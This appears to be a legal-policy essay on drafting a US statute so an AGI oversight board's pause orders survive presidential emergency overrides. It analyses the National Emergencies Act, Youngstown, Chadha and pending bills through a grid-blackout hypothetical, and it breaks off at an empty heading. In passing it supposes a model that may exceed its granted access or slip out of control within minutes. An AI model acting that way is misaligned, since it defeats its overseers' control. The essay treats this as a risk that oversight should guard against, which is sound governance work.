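# Drafting an AGI Oversight Statute to Withstand Emergency Override

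## What an AGI oversight board is and how an emergency could displace it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive ability. An AGI oversight board is a body that Congress would create by statute, with power to approve, inspect or pause work on the most advanced AI systems, whether by private companies or government projects. Its orders would be binding, so a developer could not resume paused work until the board lifted the order, even if the developer or a government department disagreed.

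In an emergency override, the executive branch suspends, bypasses or replaces a board decision, citing an emergency or national security. American presidents have many emergency powers. Congress granted some, often decades before anyone thought of regulating AI, and presidents claim others directly under the Constitution. A statute that creates a board therefore has to both grant the board powers and specify what happens to them when a president claims that an emergency leaves no time for a vote.

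### A board with binding authority

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes such a board in some detail in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She assumes that the United States government has brought AGI development into a single project under its control. She asks how to make that project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether centralizing development would be wise.

Hastings-Woodhouse's board would be made up of civilian technical experts. An act of Congress would give them authority over whether the project may train a large model at a new threshold of computing power, and whether staff may use a model inside the project for particular research tasks. The project would reach a checkpoint before training starts, after the long first stage of training, before any internal use, and each time somebody wants to give the model more access to systems, data or computing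 resources. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in the setting where it will run. The project would stop there unless a supermajority of the board voted to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse expects such stops because nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025.

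Any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent danger could also halt a training run immediately. They might have to give the project's compliance and risk teams a written justification within an hour, and a credible threat would be reported to the board and a senior executive-branch official a few hours later. The board has final authority to resume training or extend the pause. The president may also order an immediate halt to any training run, but Hastings-Woodhouse does not give the president the power to restart one.

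She models the appointment of members on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. It has up to five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party. It has much less power than she wants, since the department must respond to its recommendations but may reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the closer analogy because its five commissioners make binding policy on reactor safety.

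She also limits the board to questions of technical safety. The wider policy establishment decides how to use a model for strategic purposes and whether to negotiate with a rival state after a pause. She concedes that no bright line separates safety questions from strategic ones. In an emergency, a president who wanted a paused model switched on would call the choice strategic, while the board would call its pause a safety finding. Her sections on pauses and on the board contain no rule for settling that dispute.

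### Federal law in December 2026

No federal statute in force appears to create a board like this. In September, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that Congress had so far done little to rein in the AI industry. In November, the law firm Crowell & Moring surveyed the proposed bills and frameworks in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). As the firm describes them, several would let a cabinet secretary or an agency stop a dangerous model, but none of these would give that power to an expert board with binding votes.

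The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its rules in place. The House version generally sets the threshold for "advanced" at 10²⁵ computing operations in training, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. After the pause, developers would need federal approval to deploy. The bill includes a board of experts, but the board would only advise the department, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A member of the president's cabinet would decide on approvals, so a president who wanted a particular model released might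 only have to instruct the secretary, without using emergency powers. The summary doesn't mention emergencies. The bill was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

An older Senate bill, Josh Hawley's S. 2938, would set up a mandatory testing program in the Energy Department and fine violators at least $1 million a day. Legisletter's page on the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action after the bill's referral to committee in September 2025.

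*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill on the largest AI models, includes emergency powers. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on July 23, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without the full written finding, and even without notice if the danger left no time for it. A provisional order would expire within 45 days. A final order would require the written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. Congress would have to receive a copy of every order within three days.

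The secretary must consult an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but needs nobody's agreement. The secretary appoints that official, who would run the office that carries out the act. A critic points out in *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* that the only basis for the post is one line in the bill's definitions.

Section 8(l) is more relevant to a board. Its exclusivity clause makes the secretary's orders the only means by which any federal officer, including the president, may restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Under its express-reference clause, no other law counts as permission for such a restriction unless it refers to section 8 by name. At least one pending bill would therefore bind the president by name in an AI emergency. But its drafters meant to protect developers from a government that tries to stop a model by some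 other legal path. The subsection would not cover a presidential order to deploy a model, or an order to stop one for reasons unconnected with catastrophic risk.

These bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce them, and Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for legislation on frontier models, which a Republican president could still veto.

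The executive branch has meanwhile chosen voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order set up a scheme for reviewing frontier models, which *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* (Center for Cybersecurity Policy) describes as collaborative rather than regulatory. On September 29, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board of directors that oversees the other layers. The board's members owe their duties to the company, and the Accord gives no public body the power to overrule the board.

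Five days later the president announced a Super Intelligence Force. Its four leaders include Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. It will coordinate federal policy and report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by early February 2027. Crowell & Moring does not describe it as having authority to approve or pause a model.

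If a government AGI project started tomorrow, its designers would have few existing templates to use. The research organization Forethought, in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, expects that such a project would probably form in response to a crisis, and that crises favor templates that already exist. It recommends writing one in advance that includes governance boards representing several parties, oversight that still works under classification, sunset clauses (dates on which a power ends unless renewed) and mandatory outside audits. Writing the emergency provisions in advance matters even more, because a Congress that creates a board during a crisis will be deciding how far to limit the president when it is least inclined to do so.

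### Three routes around the board

Suppose a foreign state uses an AI system to attack the power grid and blacks out several states. An American company has a model that its engineers believe could find and remove the intruders' software faster than human teams can. Two months earlier, the oversight board had paused that model because the company could not show that the model would stay within the access its operators gave it. The president declares a national emergency and orders the company to deploy the model on the grid operators' networks that night.

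One way a president could try to displace the board is by declaring a national emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act, a declaration activates powers in other statutes, subject to reporting and yearly renewal. The best known of these statutes is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most American sanctions. IEEPA covers transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has some interest, so it is poorly suited to ordering a domestic company to switch on its own software, though government lawyers might cite a foreign investor's stake in the company.

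The president may not need to declare an emergency. Some statutes grant powers that are available in ordinary times, or whenever an official finds a need for them. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize contracts for the national defense, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of it might allow the government to concentrate AGI development under its control, but notes that others dispute whether this is feasible in practice. In the hypothetical, a priority contract for the paused model would be the obvious tool. A clause that protected the board only "during a national emergency" would not apply if the president used such a contract without declaring an emergency.

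Finally, a president could rely directly on the Constitution. Article II vests the executive power in the president and makes the president commander in chief. Lincoln relied on these powers at the start of the Civil War, when he blockaded Southern ports, enlarged the army and spent money that Congress had not authorized. A president facing an ongoing attack on the grid would claim a duty to repel it, with or without a statute.

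These routes call for different wording, because a provision that blocks one may leave the others open. A president can also leave the board's powers intact but change its votes by firing members, which raises separate constitutional questions.

### What a clear prohibition does to presidential power

The leading case on the Constitution route is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had rejected a proposal for such a power in 1947, when it wrote the Taft-Hartley labor law. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote the majority opinion, but later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, which sorted presidential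 acts according to what Congress had done about the subject.

When Congress has expressly or implicitly authorized an act, the president has his own powers plus all that Congress can delegate, and anyone who challenges the act carries a heavy burden. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president has only his own authority. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight," where presidential and congressional power may overlap and congressional silence or inertia can invite the president to act. When the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb." He has only his own constitutional powers minus any that Congress has over the matter, and a court can uphold him only by concluding that Congress could not legislate on the point at all.

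Jackson placed the steel seizure in the category where presidential power is at its "lowest ebb", although no statute expressly forbade it, because Congress had passed several laws on when the government may take over private property and Truman had followed none of them. Courts cannot be relied on to infer a prohibition from related laws in this way. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court found that no related law authorized the president to suspend private claims against Iran, but it still read those laws, together with a long history of congressional acquiescence, as a sign that Congress accepted the suspension.

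If the statute in the hypothetical only let the board pause models, the government's lawyers would deny that the president was defying Congress. They would argue that the Defense Production Act authorizes the order, and that Congress knew about that act when it created the board and chose to leave it unchanged. If a court agreed, the president would move from the weakest of Jackson's categories to the strongest on the same facts. A prohibition on deploying a paused model is therefore effective only if the same statute also prevents the president from relying on other laws to authorize the deployment.

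Even then the president might win. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) the Court let the president disregard a statute on how passports record a birth in Jerusalem, because it held that only the president can recognize foreign governments. A president in the hypothetical would try to justify the order under a similarly exclusive power, the command of forces against an attack in progress. That argument looks weak if the model belongs to a private company and would run on the networks of civilian utilities, since Truman's lawyers invoked the commander-in-chief power to justify seizing privately owned steel mills and lost. It would be much stronger for a model that the military runs on its own computers. This is one reason a statute creating a board over a government project, the kind Hastings-Woodhouse describes, needs more careful wording than one creating a board over companies.

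### Whether AI will make emergencies permanent

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a former attorney in the Justice Department's National Security Division, thinks AI will make this contest much more frequent. In his October 2025 lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), he named emergency powers as the first of five mechanisms through which AI will concentrate authority in the presidency. He argues that courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies, so the real limit on emergency power has been that emergencies were rare and temporary, and that AI removes this limit by giving adversaries cheap and constant means of attack, keeping the threat permanently heightened.

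He gives the example of an AI-run attack on critical infrastructure such as the power grid. Within hours, the president invokes IEEPA, the Defense Production Act and inherent Article II authority together. The crisis might pass in 48 hours, but the surveillance set up to meet it stays in place and becomes the baseline for the next emergency. The president finishes acting before Congress can react, and classification hides the details. He adds that the president's own AI systems may soon assess the threat. In this example, the evidence for overriding a safety board would then come from an AI system that no outsider had examined.

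Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies already in force, which suggests that emergencies had stopped being temporary well before AI was a factor. His claim that courts defer to presidents rests mostly on cases in which Congress supported the president. Congress ratified Lincoln's early war measures after the fact, and it had passed the immigration statute on which the first Trump administration's travel ban relied. It also made it a crime to disobey the military orders behind *Korematsu*, the 1944 decision that upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. In *Youngstown*, which he lists as an exception, Congress had opposed the president's position. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs is further evidence that judges will read an emergency statute closely even when a president has declared an emergency under it. Courts do defer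 to presidents, but their deference seems to depend on what Congress has enacted more than his account allows. That is mildly encouraging for anyone drafting a board's protections, though Rozenshtein is doubtful about legislation because presidents can veto limits on their own power and narrowly interpret the ones that survive.

An old argument about speed favors the president. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *Federalist* No. 70 (1788) that one person can act with more decisiveness, secrecy and dispatch than a group. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting in *Youngstown*, argued that a president who meets a sudden threat to defense production must be able to hold things steady until Congress can act. He added that Truman had informed Congress at once and promised to abide by its decision. AI strengthens this argument. Rozenshtein describes a cyber exchange that ends within three minutes of the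 first intrusion, and Hastings-Woodhouse allows that an AI system might conceivably slip out of control within hours or minutes. A board that waits for a safety case and a supermajority cannot act that fast, and its members may also lack the intelligence reports that the president has read.

Speed matters most for stopping a model, and Hastings-Woodhouse already gives the president that power. Deploying a model, by contrast, can do harm that a later vote will not undo. A statute can also allow the president to act quickly. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders let an official act first and justify the action within a fixed number of days, although the bill allows this only for restrictions. Vinson's argument is strongest when Congress has not yet addressed the problem, and much weaker when Congress has foreseen a blackout and specified in the statute whether a president may release a paused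 model.

The remaining disagreement is about who should bear the risk of error. In the hypothetical, every hour of delay does harm, perhaps including deaths, and the president is better placed than the board to judge that harm. But even during the blackout, the company still cannot show that the model will stay within its permissions, and the order would give the model access to the grid's control systems.

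## The National Emergencies Act: reports, yearly expiry and a lost congressional veto

A president who declared an emergency during the blackout would do so under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) describes American emergency law as a bargain in which the president gets extraordinary legal leeway in a sudden crisis, but only until the crisis passes or Congress has time to act. The Act was supposed to keep that leeway temporary. Most of its limits are still law, but presidents meet them with little effort, and the Supreme Court removed the most important one, the congressional veto, in 1983.

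### The procedure Congress set up

Before 1976 a declared emergency had no end date, and a declaration for one purpose could make emergency powers available for many others. A special Senate committee reported in 1973 that four emergencies were still in force, the oldest dating from March 1933, when Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks. It also found more than 470 provisions that gave the president extra powers in a crisis. According to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, the committee found them by searching for words such as "invasion" and "insurrection" in the only searchable database of federal law, which was at an Air Force facility in Colorado. The Act ended the powers that rested on the old emergencies and set rules for new ones. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel goes through those rules title by title in *Emergency Statutes That Do Not Expressly Require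 a National Emergency Declaration* (2016).

The president first declares the emergency, sends the declaration to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The Act does not define an emergency, so the decision to declare one depends almost entirely on the president's judgment.

The president must then name the statutes whose powers the government will use, and no official may use an emergency power before that. But the president can name more statutes later, by executive order, under a declaration already in force. This weakens the safeguard in the blackout example. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026) announced an emergency, declared on August 26, 2026, over the security of the bulk-power system, the network that generates and carries electricity at high voltage. Another emergency, over malicious cyber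 activity, has run since April 2015. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, updated in June 2026, lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI among the orders that amended it. So a president might only need to issue an order adding a statute to one of these declarations, rather than declare a new emergency.

During an emergency, the president and the agencies must keep a file of the significant orders and rules they issue under it and send them to Congress. The president must also report periodically on what the government has spent on the emergency. The Act sets no penalty for late or incomplete reports. Spending figures would also do little to help Congress review an AI override, because ordering a company to switch on a finished model costs the government almost nothing.

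Every emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the 90 days before, the president publishes a notice continuing it. Each house of Congress must also meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it.

The 1976 text also let Congress end an emergency at any time by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the president does not sign. Deadlines in the Act forced such a resolution out of committee and onto the floor. Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto* (2026) points out that senators could not filibuster it, because under the Act each house "shall vote" on it.

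Once an emergency ends, officials must stop using the powers that depended on it. The Act makes exceptions, including one for actions already taken. In the blackout example, a vote to end the emergency could stop further orders to the company, but it would not undo what the model had already done on the grid operators' networks.

### The end of the legislative veto

The Supreme Court ended the congressional veto in an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a student, had overstayed his visa, and the immigration authorities suspended his deportation. The House of Representatives voted to reverse that decision under a provision of immigration law that let either chamber do so alone. The Court held that the vote was legislation because it changed Chadha's legal rights. Under the Constitution, Congress can legislate only by passing a measure in both houses and presenting it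 to the president, who may veto it.

Testimony to the House Judiciary Committee (2022) explains that the emergencies law used the strongest type of legislative veto, which required both chambers to act. The veto still failed the second requirement, because a concurrent resolution passes both houses but never goes to the president. Within weeks of *Chadha*, the Court also affirmed, without a full opinion, a ruling against a two-house veto over Federal Trade Commission rules. In 1985 Congress replaced the Act's concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

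Weitzman (2021) argues in *Back to Good* that the original veto was defensible because the president has no inherent emergency powers, only those Congress delegates, so Congress should be able to set the terms. The argument has some force, but if a drafter relied on it, the board's protection would depend on the Court changing its position.

The 1985 change made it much easier for a president to keep an emergency in force. Under the original text, a president needed a majority in one house to block termination. Now a president can veto the resolution and needs only 34 senators or 146 representatives to sustain the veto, if every member votes. The Miller Center's *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies* says that, in practice, Congress "needs a veto-proof majority."

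In February 2019, President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to get money for a wall, after Congress had refused most of what he asked for. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with twelve Republicans in favor. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of two thirds. Both houses passed a second resolution that September, which he also vetoed. Under the original 1976 text, the votes of the two houses would have ended the emergency in March 2019. It ran until President Biden terminated it on his first day in office, and Trump reinstated it on the first day of his second term. Meanwhile, the dispute over the money had moved to the courts, where it depended on other statutes.

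Congress has used the joint resolution successfully once, to end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023. Biden, who had already planned to let the emergency end a month later, signed that resolution.

### The tariff votes and the House calendar

In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drugs, migration and the trade deficit, and used them to impose tariffs under IEEPA, the sanctions law. The Senate voted 51 to 48 in April to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. At the end of that month a resolution against the worldwide tariffs failed on a 49 to 49 tie. In October the Senate passed three resolutions in three days, on Brazil (52 to 48), Canada (50 to 46) and the worldwide tariffs (51 to 47).

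The House voted on none of them that year because its leaders had stopped the Act's deadlines from running. A House committee has 15 calendar days to report a termination resolution, and the full House must normally vote within three more. On March 11, 2025, the House adopted a procedural rule for a spending bill. Under an unrelated provision in that rule, no day in the rest of the session counted as a calendar day for a resolution against the emergencies declared on February 1, so the 15 days could not run out. A rule adopted in April did the same for the worldwide tariffs, and another in September extended the block to the end of January 2026.

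When the leadership tried to extend it again in February, the House refused by 217 to 214. The next day it voted 219 to 211 to end the Canada emergency, with six Republicans joining nearly all the Democrats.

This was lawful because the Constitution lets each house make its own rules, and the Act expressly acknowledges that either house may change the deadlines. A statute can order Congress to vote within 15 days on an override of the oversight board, but a bare majority of one chamber can suspend that deadline.

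The Supreme Court ended the tariffs nine days after the House vote, ruling that IEEPA does not authorize them. The emergencies remained in effect, and the Brennan Center's June list records several amendments to the Canada order but no termination. This is useful evidence for a drafter because opponents won by showing that the power did not cover tariffs, after a year of votes on whether an emergency existed had changed nothing.

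### Expiry in practice

The yearly expiry date has mostly ended emergencies that presidents no longer wanted. Some lapsed, including the 2009 emergency over H1N1 influenza and a 2020 emergency over imports of critical minerals. The Brennan Center could find no notice ending or continuing either one. A May 2020 emergency over the bulk-power system lapsed the same way after Biden suspended the order behind it. That lapse did not prevent Trump from declaring an emergency on the same subject in August 2026. A sunset limits a president very little if he can declare the emergency again.

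Most of the others continue. The oldest is President Carter's emergency over Iran from November 1979. In September 2026 Trump extended the emergency that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, the 25th renewal in a row according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. His stated reason was that "the terrorist threat continues," a phrase that also appears in Biden's 2024 notice, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*. Neither president had to offer evidence or get anyone's agreement. Truthout also quotes Julie Myers Wood, a Treasury official when the sanctions against terrorists began, who wrote that nobody had decided the framework should be permanent but letting it lapse was "unthinkable."

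The total has grown accordingly. Healy (2024) told a Senate committee in May that 43 emergencies were in force, compared with four in 1976. The Preamble reported 48 by March 2026. Counts differ by a few, partly because some orders widen an older emergency instead of declaring a new one.

The six-monthly review has had even less effect. Truthout cites earlier reports that found no evidence of Congress carrying it out properly. Skipping it has no legal consequence either. In *Beacon Products v. Reagan* (1987), a federal appeals court rejected businesses' argument that the emergency behind the trade embargo on Nicaragua had lapsed because Congress had missed its review.

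An expiry date rightly puts the burden on the person who wants the emergency to last, but the president can meet that burden alone with a single paragraph. In the blackout example, an override that expired after a year would be no better, since the same president could extend it with a notice that the cyber threat continues. Bills in Congress would require a vote of both houses to keep an emergency going.

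### Whether *Chadha* broke the Act

Most accounts attribute the Act's failure to the Supreme Court's 1983 decision. Healy told the senators that the Act failed "thanks in large part" to that decision. Dayton (2023) argued in *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system* that Congress had built a clear framework in the 1970s and that the decision broke it. He was testifying at *Never-Ending Emergencies* (2023), a House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee hearing on whether the Act needed reform.

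The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dead Letter, Live Practice* (2025) disagrees with the usual account. Its author, who spent five years working to reform emergency powers, once accepted that account, as an earlier post sets out. The paper argues instead that the real failure was that Congress had not used its veto effectively before the Court took it away. On this view, Congress might not use the veto even if it were restored.

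The Act's early history doesn't settle this, because presidents declared only two emergencies under it between 1976 and the *Chadha* decision. Both were Carter's, during the Iran hostage crisis, and Congress had little reason to end either. The later record partly supports both sides. In 2019 both houses voted to end the border emergency, and in 2025 and 2026 both voted, on separate resolutions, to end the Canada emergency. The original procedure would have let those majorities end both emergencies. But Congress has rarely tried to end the sanctions emergencies that make up most of the total, and a legislative veto has no effect unless majorities vote to use it. *Chadha* therefore explains why the border and Canada votes failed, but not why a declaration from 1979 is still in force.

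The Foundation's post also argues that the legislative veto never really disappeared. Congress has kept writing versions into law since 1983, and some work in practice, especially those that require an agency to get a committee's approval. The post cites the political scientist Louis Fisher, who showed in 1993 that statutes could get much the same result with softer words such as "notification." Agencies tend to comply because they must ask the same committees for money every year.

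Such an arrangement could restrain a department that ran a government AGI project over many years and needed annual funding. It would be much less useful on the night of the blackout, when the president wants one order carried out once and no court would enforce the arrangement.

### The exemption trap

The National Emergencies Act grants no substantive powers itself, and a declaration under it only activates powers in other laws. It would therefore be a mistake to try to protect the oversight board from emergency declarations by exempting it from the Act. Roughly 150 provisions contain such powers, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation, and they include calling up military reservists and building military bases. The Brennan Center has published a catalogue of these provisions that records when presidents have used each one.

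*Chadha* concerned how Congress may act, and courts can still decide whether a particular power covers what the president has done. A commentator wrongly told President Trump that under *Chadha* nobody can challenge an emergency declaration in court, and that only two thirds of both houses can undo one. Sample's *An Emergency Built to Order* calls the case a non sequitur and quotes the election-law scholar Rick Hasen, who replied that the president has no role in running elections and that calling something a national emergency doesn't change that.

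The 2016 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel resolved a dispute about which laws the Act governs. Some statutes, such as the one on calling up the Ready Reserve, grant a power during a national emergency "declared by the President." Others, such as the one that lets the Coast Guard recall retired officers, grant a power "in time of national emergency" without saying who declares it. A 1978 opinion had applied the Act to a statute that did not mention a declaration, but a 1982 opinion had indicated that the Act did not cover such statutes.

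Presidential practice also varied. When President George W. Bush suspended federal wage rules for workers rebuilding after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, he found a national emergency "within the meaning of" the wage statute itself. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Our national non-emergencies, or A Panegyric to Orwell* describes this wording as unique. According to the Brennan Center, he did not cite the National Emergencies Act until he revoked the suspension two months later.

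The Office concluded that the Act governs both groups of statutes. Nothing in its text confines it to laws that mention a presidential declaration. Antonin Scalia, who ran the same office in 1975, had also told Congress that the new rules would apply to statutes that did not specify who declares the emergency. Under the opinion, the Act covers these laws "unless Congress has exempted such a statute," and Congress exempted several in 1976. For those laws, the Act does not require a declaration, a statement of the powers being used or a yearly renewal, which helps the officials who use the powers but not the people affected.

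If the AGI statute contained the sentence "The National Emergencies Act shall not apply to this title," and the title also allowed the president to halt a training run in time of national emergency, the president could order a halt without declaring an emergency, and the halt would not be subject to yearly expiry. The exemption would not strengthen the board's own pause orders.

A broader version would be worse. If the sentence read "The National Emergencies Act shall not apply to any advanced AI system," government lawyers could argue that it removed the Act's conditions on every emergency power they might use on such a system. On that reading, statutes that mention a declaration by the president would still require one, but the president would no longer have to name the powers, report on them or renew the emergency each year. Statutes that refer only to a time of national emergency might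 not require even the declaration. A court could well reject that reading as the opposite of what Congress meant, but the wording would still give the government an argument in a case where a judge may have only hours to decide.

The AGI statute therefore has to provide that no power available in an emergency authorizes anyone to suspend, change or bypass a board order, or to deploy a model that the board has paused. Any emergency power that the statute creates should remain subject to the National Emergencies Act and to any stricter limits Congress adds.

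The exclusion also has to cover powers that need no emergency declaration, such as those in the Defense Production Act, which Scalia used as his example in 1975. Describing the forbidden result is safer than listing the statutes the president may not use, because the lawyers drafting the president's order will look for one the list left out.

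## The ARTICLE ONE and REPUBLIC Acts: ending emergencies unless Congress approves them

A president can currently keep an emergency going until two thirds of both houses vote to end it. Several bills would reverse that default, ending an emergency after 30 days unless a majority of both houses voted to continue it. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”* (Aftergood, 2019) describes an early Senate version. The latest version is H.R. 10132, the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), which Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, introduced in the House on August 20.

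The bill does not mention AI, but it would limit how long many emergency overrides of an AGI oversight board could last, and its wording is a detailed example of a congressional check that *Chadha* permits.

### The 30-day limit

Under section 202 of the bill, a declaration lapses 30 calendar days after the president issues it unless a joint resolution approving it has become law. Each power on the president's list of statutes also lapses after 30 days unless Congress approves it. If the president later adds a statute by executive order, a new 30-day limit applies to that power. An approved emergency lasts up to a year, and renewing it requires another executive order and another joint resolution.

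Requiring Congress to approve emergencies by joint resolution satisfies *Chadha* because both houses pass the resolution and the president signs it. Presidents will rarely veto a measure that approves their own emergencies. If every member votes, 51 senators or 218 representatives could end an emergency by rejecting the resolution, and either chamber could end one by not voting on it.

The change would also defeat the tactic that House leaders used to protect the tariff emergencies in 2025. Leaders could still stop counting the days toward a required vote, but the emergency would then expire. Cohen's other bill, the National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025, is weaker on this point. It would let a declaration run for 20 session days in the Senate and 20 legislative days in the House. Those days pass only when the chambers meet, so a long recess would extend the emergency.

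Under Section 201(c), if Congress does not approve an emergency, the president could not declare another "with respect to the same circumstances" for the rest of that term. The bill does not define that phrase. If the foreign state in the blackout example broke into a different utility six weeks later, government lawyers would call that a new emergency. If attacks are as constant as Rozenshtein expects, they would usually have a new attack to cite. An AGI statute could avoid the problem by barring a second override of the same pause order, whatever event the president cited.

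### Getting to a vote

Any member of either house could introduce a resolution of approval. If a committee did not report it within ten calendar days, the full chamber could take it up anyway. The Senate would debate for at most four hours on whether to consider it and at most ten hours on the resolution, which would rule out a filibuster. The House could act from the third legislative day after the committee finished, with two hours of debate. Congress could therefore finish within the 30 days even if the committees did nothing.

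The 30 days would keep running during a recess. The leaders of both houses could recall members early, but only with the minority leaders' agreement and only if they thought the public interest warranted it.

If an armed attack or another national emergency left Congress "physically unable to convene," the 30 days would begin on the first day it met. Until then only the one-year limit would apply, so an override could last up to a year without a vote. The bill does not specify who decides that Congress cannot meet, and a blackout that grounded flights could easily start a dispute over that. An AGI statute that borrowed this rule would therefore need a much shorter outer limit or a named official to make the finding.

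The president would also have to send a report with each declaration, giving the reasons for it, its expected duration, the planned actions and the statutes behind them. Further reports would follow every six months. They would go to the Speaker, the House minority leader and one committee in each chamber. A president who planned to override the board would have to tell Congress but not the board, even though the board's members could best judge what the model might do.

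### What approval and expiry would do to an override

Members could amend a resolution of approval only by removing or restoring statutes on the president's list. Congress could therefore accept that the blackout was an emergency but remove the statute behind the deployment order.

If Congress left that statute in, section 203(c) would become the key safeguard. It provides that approving an emergency does not grant or modify any statutory power, so an override that the AGI statute prohibited would remain prohibited after Congress approved the emergency. Without section 203(c), the government could argue that the resolution had authorized the override and moved the president into the strongest of Justice Jackson's categories. If that argument succeeded, Congress would have authorized the override by a simple majority in a fast-track vote, whereas an ordinary amendment to the AGI statute would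 normally need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

When an emergency ended, officials would have to stop using the emergency powers, and contracts made under those powers would terminate, including the contract to run the model in the blackout example. But the bill would not require anyone to take the model off the grid operators' networks, delete copies or revoke the passwords it had used. It also has no rule on whether orders set aside under emergency powers come back into force. The AGI statute would have to provide that the board's pause resumes automatically and that the operators must undo the model's access.

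Section 201(d) is an express-reference clause that repeats wording from the 1976 Act. A later law overrides the new limits only if it names them and declares that it supersedes them. If Congress rushed through a new emergency power on the night of the blackout, the 30-day limit would still apply unless the drafters expressly excluded it. The same wording could protect the board from a careless sentence in a spending bill, although one Congress may not be able to bind a later one in this way.

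### The exception for sanctions emergencies

Section 204 applies the new limits to every national emergency except those that rest solely on IEEPA, the sanctions law. The bill moves the old rules for those emergencies into a separate title, so the president would still renew them by notice and Congress would still need to overcome a veto to end them. If the president uses any other emergency power in the same emergency, the 30-day rule applies to the whole emergency, including the IEEPA powers.

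This is a large exception, because most of the emergencies are sanctions emergencies. Cohen begins his argument for the bill with one of them in his office's release, *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act Requiring Congressional Approval* (2026): "An emergency declared during the Carter Administration should not still be in effect." Carter's order on Iran invoked IEEPA, so the bill appears to exempt that emergency. This is slightly uncertain, because section 6(b) applies the new renewal rule to existing emergencies without repeating the exception. But supporters of the 2024 version, which had the same wording, read it as exempting emergencies that rely solely on IEEPA.

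Their reason, given in a coalition letter published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, was that IEEPA raises "unique considerations" that need separate legislation. Thallam (2024), who worked on the 2019 version as a Senate committee aide, writes in *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* that he remembers no member disagreeing with its principle. The members debated only its scope, including whether it should cover IEEPA.

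For AI, the exception matters most where foreign money or customers are involved. A president could declare an emergency over foreign threats to American AI, cite IEEPA alone, and argue that a foreign investor's stake in an AI company brings its model under that law. The argument may well fail, but the bill would not require Congress to vote on the emergency after 30 days. The president could also declare two emergencies over the same blackout, one citing IEEPA and one citing other emergency laws, and only the second would need approval. Even if Congress refused, the president might still be able to declare an IEEPA emergency, because the bar on redeclaring covers only emergencies under the new title, not those under the old rules.

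The bill also does not affect powers that do not depend on a national emergency, such as the power to issue priority contracts under the Defense Production Act. Thallam compares emergency powers to tools in a vault and the National Emergencies Act to a rule about who holds the key. The ARTICLE ONE Act would make it harder to keep an emergency in force, but it would leave most of the powers that an emergency unlocks unchanged.

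### The REPUBLIC Act's additions

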